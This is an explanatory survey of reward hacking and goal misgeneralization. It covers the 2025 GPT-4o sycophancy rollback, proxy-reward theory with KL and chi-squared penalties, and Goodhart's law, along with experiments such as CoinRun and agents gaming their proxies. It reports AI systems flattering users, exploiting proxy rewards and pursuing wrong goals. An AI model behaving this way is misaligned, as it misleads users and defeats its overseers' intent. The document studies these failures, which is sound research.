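The method worked poorly on sycophancy. On one collection of tasks, correction reduced the larger Skywork Qwen model's agreement with wrong users from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions where the model was wrong and the user was right, it also reduced agreement from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On mathematics, it increased the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong users. Linear probes were also poor at separating agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77. If the activations represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, subtracting a direction cannot remove only the harmful kind. The researchers also class style as a complex bias, since its sources vary with the prompt.

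Correcting length, uncertainty, order and confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues call this no meaningful loss, but their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The length correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For the four newer models, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.2 points. Correcting one bias may also strengthen another when a policy is trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a language model's answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate.

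### When the judgements are biased too

The robots' reward models failed even when every label was correct. Human raters can also introduce errors by preferring the wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward model's scores. If raters systematically favour responses that agree with the user, a reward model fitted to their choices will too. For example, if 60 per cent of raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Fitting the data better does not remove this gap, just as predicting cost more accurately would not have made the health algorithm measure need.

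An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed what can happen when such judgements affect a product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

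The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain.

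Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual checks. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group using the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were positive. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it and it had research projects on related problems.

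The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies users prefer, and how much people use the product. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that flatters them more will do well on such a test for the same reason it did well in training. Only the expert testers raised doubts, and theirs was the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a fixed set of questions.

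OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. When training GPT-5, released that August, it also scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Some improvement was likely because OpenAI had trained the model to lower a score of this kind. In early measurements on real traffic, which are more convincing, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

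## Why can optimising a well-correlated reward make things worse?

In Tien and colleagues' tests, the larger reward network correlated closely with the true reward only until a policy began to learn from it. Such a correlation can vanish because it describes only the behaviour that people measured, and optimisation changes the behaviour.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They argue that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Someone who wants to shorten car journeys might reward average speed, because human drivers who go faster tend to have shorter journeys. The definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

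A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, otherwise 0].

The discount γ gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, and all the weights add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy.

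A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward, weighted by the base policy's occupancy measure, is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy collects less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never plausible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A mediocre policy that still beats the base policy does not count as reward hacking. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount about things the base policy seldom does.

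### A rare action

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions. Action A has a true reward of 0, B of 1 and C of −10, while the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 2. The base policy picks C once in 10,000 times and otherwise picks A or B equally often. Under this policy, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.511, the proxy has one of 0.500, and their covariance is 0.248, so

r = 0.248 / (0.511 × 0.500) = 0.97.

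The best policy for the proxy nevertheless always picks C, which lowers the average true reward from 0.499 to −10. The rarer the untested action, the better the proxy looks:

| How often the base policy picks C | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 |
| Never | 1.00 |

Every row has the same rewards, and the same disastrous policy maximises the proxy. The correlation also does not show whether C is bad. If the true rewards were about +14 for C, 0.005 for A and 0.99 for B, the true reward would have the same average, standard deviation and correlation of 0.97 with the proxy.

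Learned rewards can easily be proxies of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. A reward model that fits well under the base policy will therefore correlate highly with the true reward, even if it is wrong about actions that policy rarely takes.

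### How large can the loss be?

The paper's main theorem limits the damage by measuring how far a new policy moves from the base policy. It uses the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures:

χ² = average, over what the new policy does, of (new occupancy / base occupancy) − 1.

A policy that always picks C does so 10,000 times as often as the base policy, so χ² is 9,999. For a policy that always picks B, χ² is about 1. The theorem states that

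gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. Both gains are relative to the base policy.

| New policy | Proxy gain / σ′ | √((1 − r²) × χ²) | Guaranteed change in true reward | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.0 | 0.23 | at least +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Always C | 3.0 | 23.5 | at least −10.8 | −10.5 |

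The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

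In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter bound and use it to train policies against a whole set of possible rewards. For the policy that always picks C, this bound equals the real loss of 10.5, because with three actions only two reward functions have the required average, standard deviation and correlation, and the true one is the worse of the two.

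Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective:

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ′√(1 − r²).

In the example, λ is 0.117, so always picking C scores 2 − 11.7 = −9.7, while always picking B scores 0.88. The best policy under this objective picks B about 99.9 per cent of the time and C about 0.1 per cent, and has a true reward of 0.99.

The guarantee applies only to policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does. It also does not ensure an improvement, because in some environments the bound never rises above zero even though some policy would beat the base policy on both rewards. In practice, the most awkward requirement is knowing r. A designer who measured the true rewards of 1,000 actions from the base policy would have a 90 per cent chance of not seeing C. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1 and the recommended penalty zero.

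### Which distance to penalise

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise a different distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities of the new policy and the old one. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities, so it grows slowly when the new policy does something the old one hardly ever did. Always picking B gives a KL divergence of 0.69 and a √χ² of 1, while always picking C gives a KL divergence of only 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) and a √χ² of 100.

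The next table shows the policy that is best for the proxy minus each penalty, at different penalty strengths.

| Strength of penalty | KL: share of C (%) | KL: true reward | √χ²: share of C (%) | √χ²: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 81.5 | −7.97 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −10.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

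As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then collapses. A well-chosen KL penalty works nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty, but its range of safe strengths is much narrower. A designer who cannot see the true reward doesn't know where that range ends.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because small changes in action can accumulate over many steps. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give less insulin left patients with glucose usually far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalising divergence between action probabilities cannot give a guarantee like theirs in general. For almost any such penalty, there is an environment in which the penalised score goes up while the true reward goes down.

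For a language model that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent if the whole reply counts as one action, because the model never reaches a later state in which a small change could grow. They stop being equivalent when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because the user's answers and the tools' output then depend on the model's earlier actions. Most current agents work this way, so the distinction matters more now than when the paper appeared.

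### Five simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings where optimising a proxy goes wrong:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The policy trained on speed alone blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.
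- In pandemic control, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In glucose control, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In the language task, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

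The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in all five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with values for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
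| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy prevented this in all five settings. Policies trained with it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic setting. A policy that stays close to the base policy can't improve on it much if good behaviour looks very different from what the base policy does.

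The evidence for comparing occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone scored best, at −10.24. In the language task, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. This selection requires access to the true reward, although the paper's plots suggest that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of strengths.

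### Low test error, high regret

People who train a reward model seldom know its correlation with the true reward, but they do measure its error on test data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked what a low error guarantees. They define the error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. They judge the resulting policy by its regret:

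regret = (best possible return − policy's return) / (best possible return − worst possible return).

Regret ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The researchers call a data distribution safe, for a chosen error ε and regret L, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

Their first result is encouraging. If the data cover every state and action, however thinly, a small enough error guarantees low regret. It is sufficient that

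ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest state and action in the data) × L.

This requirement is very strict when the rarest case has a very low probability. For repeated choices among A, B and C, with data from the base policy, the formula reduces to ε < 0.0001 × L/√2. Guaranteeing a regret below 1, which only rules out always picking C, requires an error under 0.007 per cent of the reward range. The proxy in the example is wrong by 12 points about an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true rewards span 11 points, so its error is 12 × 0.0001/11, or 0.011 per cent. The policy that maximises this proxy has a regret of 1. A realistic task has far more states and actions, many of them much rarer than C.

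The second result instead fixes the acceptable error, ε, first. Some data distributions, including realistic ones, then permit high regret. The proof starts with a bad policy whose actions are rare in the data and constructs a reward model that gives those actions a very high score but is correct everywhere else. Because the actions are so rare, the model's average error stays below ε, even though the bad policy is the best one under the learned reward.

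Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. The probabilities in any data distribution add up to 1, so at least one of these policies is covered by no more than 1 per cent of the data. Lukas Fluri suggests in a summary of the paper that chatbots may be in this position, because a harmful answer can take so many forms. A reward model may have learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English, but not those in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

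Penalising distance from a reference policy does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the second result for the usual KL penalty, which applies if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. If the reward model in the three-action example scores C at 100 instead of 2, its average error is still only 0.1 per cent of the range. But the best policy under a KL penalty picks C 68 per cent of the time, even with a penalty strength of 10. This happens because the KL divergence for always picking C is still 9.2, while the mistaken score has no upper limit.

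This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, in which the strength of the penalty depends on the correlation. Scoring C at 100 lowers the correlation from 0.97 to 0.26. The theorem's chi-squared penalty at that correlation keeps C to about 2.4 per cent, and the true reward is 0.74, still above the base policy's. A designer who looked only at the test error would have had no reason to make the penalty so strong.

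Both negative results concern the worst case. A data distribution counts as unsafe if it allows a single bad reward model, even one that training would almost never produce. In a summary, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and leaves open how much of the trouble with real systems comes from this source. I would take the results to show that low test error is not a guarantee, as the feeding robot example suggested, but they are not evidence of how often low test error is misleading.

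### Why the true reward rises first

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimising a proxy often helps before it harms. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

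With a repeated choice among three actions, the solid is just a triangle. Suppose actions X, Y and Z have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, and the policy starts by picking each a third of the time. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which mainly means picking X less often. When the share of X reaches zero, the policy is at an edge of the triangle. Moving along that edge towards Z still raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

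| Stage | Shares of X, Y and Z (%) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33, 33, 33 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Reaches the edge | 0, 45, 55 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| End of training | 0, 0, 100 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises as long as the policy moves freely in the direction of the proxy. Each time it meets a boundary it has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between proxy and true reward, training should stop as soon as

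gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

In the example, the angle is 32 degrees, so the threshold is 0.49. The proxy rises by 0.91 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, which is above the threshold, but by only 0.14 along the edge, which is below it. The rule therefore stops training when it reaches the edge, where the true reward is 0.78. A designer who wrongly thought the angle was at most 8 degrees would set the threshold too low, and training would continue to Z.

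The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

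A proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward and still be at a large angle to it. In the example with A, B and C, the correlation is 0.97 but the angle is 145 degrees, so the proxy points away from the true reward from the start. The correlation weights each action by its probability under the base policy, while the angle weights all three equally. A designer would have to test C deliberately to estimate the angle.

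### Extremal and causal failures

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can fail. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be worse than their height suggests, but usually still better than average.

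The extremal type occurs when optimisation reaches situations unlike those in which people observed the relationship. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Another is a real change in how things work, such as wind speed depending on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Action C is an extremal failure because the proxy is accurate for everything the base policy normally does.

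In the causal type, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching anyone, and the robot in the sprinkler does much the same for its tomatoes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests how this could happen with text. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Correcting the reward model would require examples of answers that someone had lengthened without adding information.

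The adversarial type requires another agent with its own goals. For example, in a probably apocryphal story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

### When is it harmless?

Any amount of optimisation is safe if the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, which happens when the angle between the two rewards is zero. Optimisation is also safe if the new policy stays close enough to the base policy that the bound remains above zero.

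Otherwise much depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. If the goal and the error are independent and follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more, the average goal among the selected cases is approximately

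m × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error).

With variances of 4 and 1, the goal rises by 0.8 for every point on the proxy. The correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising, so the researchers call this benign. A falling correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that optimisation is doing harm.

When the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the highest scores come mostly from errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the two can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct one case where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold for a top score rises.

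Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same division for KL penalties. If errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true reward, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the base policy. The errors the researchers measured in reward models for language looked light-tailed. This is some reason to think the worst theoretical cases are uncommon in current practice, although these tails are hard to measure and the researchers expect that future rewards may have heavier-tailed errors.

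### How bad is worse?

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a traffic policy that scored −2,290 would be reward hacking because the base policy scores −2,280, and so would the policy that blocked the slip roads and scored −57,380. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a single reference point cannot provide a scale for how bad a policy is. The designer chooses the base policy, and a policy slightly worse than an excellent base policy may do no harm. Regret, as Fluri and colleagues use it, does provide a scale, but it runs from the best possible policy to the worst, so a policy with a regret of 0.5 might leave people better off than before or much worse off.

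Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

The researchers' main illustration is a city that a player has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft. Without the agent, the city keeps improving. An unrelated course of events might fill the world with random blocks. This would destroy everything the player had built, but it would be very unlikely to produce the city the player would hate most. In a simpler grid world, the researchers calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9, halfway between the two, would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

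One could estimate the baseline value for the traffic simulation by running the simulation without the autonomous cars. The orthogonal value is harder to obtain because it depends on the designer's uncertainty about their own preferences, and on which probability distribution over future events has the shortest description in a chosen programming language. Marklund and colleagues argue only informally that common languages would all give similar answers.

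## Can an agent learn the wrong goal when the reward is right?

The feeding robot failed because its reward was wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct in every training episode, but pursuing a different goal would have earned the agent just as much reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward distinguishes the two failures. The feeding robot scored well on its training reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

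An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training labels are always correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on such labels, which may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. The two policies behave differently only on adversarial code that the engineer would misjudge.

### Running past the coin

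In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. In that version, the coin is at the far right of every level. Only reaching the coin earns a reward, so the reward is correct, but an agent that always runs to the right also earns it.

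In a paper published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues used the game to explicitly demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning for the first time. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. When they instead changed the contrast of the agent's images, it lost the ability to play, which is the ordinary kind of failure.

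The agent often hits the coin by accident because the coin usually lies in its path. In their paper *CoinRun* (2023), which used the game to test concept extrapolation, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues measured how often this happens. On 50,000 levels with moved coins, an ordinary agent collected 59.13 per cent of them, while a policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. Shah and colleagues provided stronger evidence that the agent was not seeking the coin: making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward.

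Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. With 2 per cent of levels altered, agents missed the coin and ran to the end in about two thirds fewer test levels. This number fell further as more levels were altered, although agents died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for an agent to collect it anywhere in a test level. The training levels therefore did not have to resemble the test levels closely, as long as they separated the coin from the end.

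The first agent's policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the end of the level. The agent also has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, and the critic had apparently learned to value the end wall. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases where it got there.

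### Corners, colours and keys

Other experiments separated the intended goal from different features that had accompanied it in training. In one maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the researchers moved the cheese. In another, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and the training did not indicate that they did.

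In the last environment, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

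### A definition of a wrong goal

Any failing policy pursues some "goal" if the goal can be "do exactly what this policy does". To exclude such cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

p_agt(τ) = average probability of the path over many possible goals, for an agent that pursues each goal with occasional random moves

p_dev(τ) = average probability of the path over many possible devices, which react to what is in front of them by a fixed table, also with occasional random moves

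A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev for its paths there. The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid where each accessible square was a possible goal. The table gives negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Goal-seeking agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
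|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four correctly, but this is an easy test because the researchers scripted the paths to imitate each kind of behaviour instead of taking them from trained agents. They acknowledge that choosing a sensible range of possible goals and assigning a probability to each is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also fits poorly when several agents act together.

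Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one, and a little tuning must be enough to make it do the intended task. The second condition may be hard to check even for CoinRun. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Such an agent would first have to learn to recognise coins, and it is unclear how much training would still count as a little tuning.

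### Shields, trees and sums

The sphere-visiting agent learned to follow its partner, even when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. Nobody had designed the environment to produce a wrong goal. The agent's training included an extra task of predicting its partner's position, but no reward for following the partner. The expert partner also disappeared at random during training episodes, so the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone.

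Shah and colleagues built other examples in which the situation changes in different ways. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes even after it had destroyed the monsters, so it got fewer apples. It had never received a reward for a shield, and its training included enough information to distinguish the intended goal from the one it learned, but favouring shields had worked well enough in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

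An agent's own progress can also cause the shift. In a simulated forest, trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, and the agent earns a reward for each tree it cuts down. While the agent was still bad at cutting, getting better always increased its reward. It then became good enough to destroy nearly the whole forest, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent never recovered.

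The language model Gopher made a similar error from only ten examples in its prompt. Each example asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for both before answering. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "ask at least one question first".

It can be difficult to tell whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative from harmless questions, then done the same with a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward may have favoured such answers. Shah and colleagues therefore list this case only as a possible example of learning the wrong goal from a correct reward.

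### More than a thousand mice

Choosing the yellow gem over the red line looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to test this. They first noticed that, in the original maze, shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and the first agent they trained in it still chose the gem.

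They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. The likely explanation is that an agent receives a picture as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. On a black background, this leads to different choices:

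| Choice | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Can detect both | Can detect only the gem |
| Yellow gem or green line | Can detect only the gem | Can detect both |

An agent that uses only the green channel would seem to care about colour in the first test, because it cannot see the red line. In the second test, it could pick the line and seem to care about shape. When the researchers gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. The random seed had therefore determined which channel they used.

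The explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line. One agent chose green lines over red lines and red lines over yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained and tested a handful of agents would probably not see this preference, but one who trained a single agent could get it by chance.

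### Looking for the levels where an agent does worst

Moving the coin in some training levels helps, but somebody has to think of doing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such levels automatically. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the wrong goal can do badly there on the true reward. If a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner, most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

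Ordinary training aims to maximise the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, with the cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this mouse, even though it could fail every level if the cheese were never in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

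Minimax regret training judges a policy by the mixture of levels on which it does worst. Its objective is

smallest, over policies, of [largest, over mixtures of levels, of (best possible return − policy's return)].

The difference in the round brackets is the regret, measured in the same units as the return. The mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there, but its regret can reach 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within 0.01 of the best value of this objective is also within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were at first.

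In practice, a program called the adversary chooses the training levels. It samples new ones, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for the agent to train on. If 10 of 1,000 sampled levels have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner will have its highest regret on those 10. The adversary keeps them, so they can make up most of the training although they were only 1 per cent of the sample. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese in these levels, its regret on them falls and other levels replace them. A more advanced adversary also makes small changes to the levels it has kept.

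The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in a version of keys and chests until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination, which edited levels and calculated the highest possible return exactly, was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

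Regret can seldom be calculated exactly outside such small worlds. The more practical adversaries estimated it using the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level, which can be far below the highest possible return. In the keys and chests environment, the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests. If an agent has never opened more than one chest on such a level and opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. With this estimate, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in that environment.

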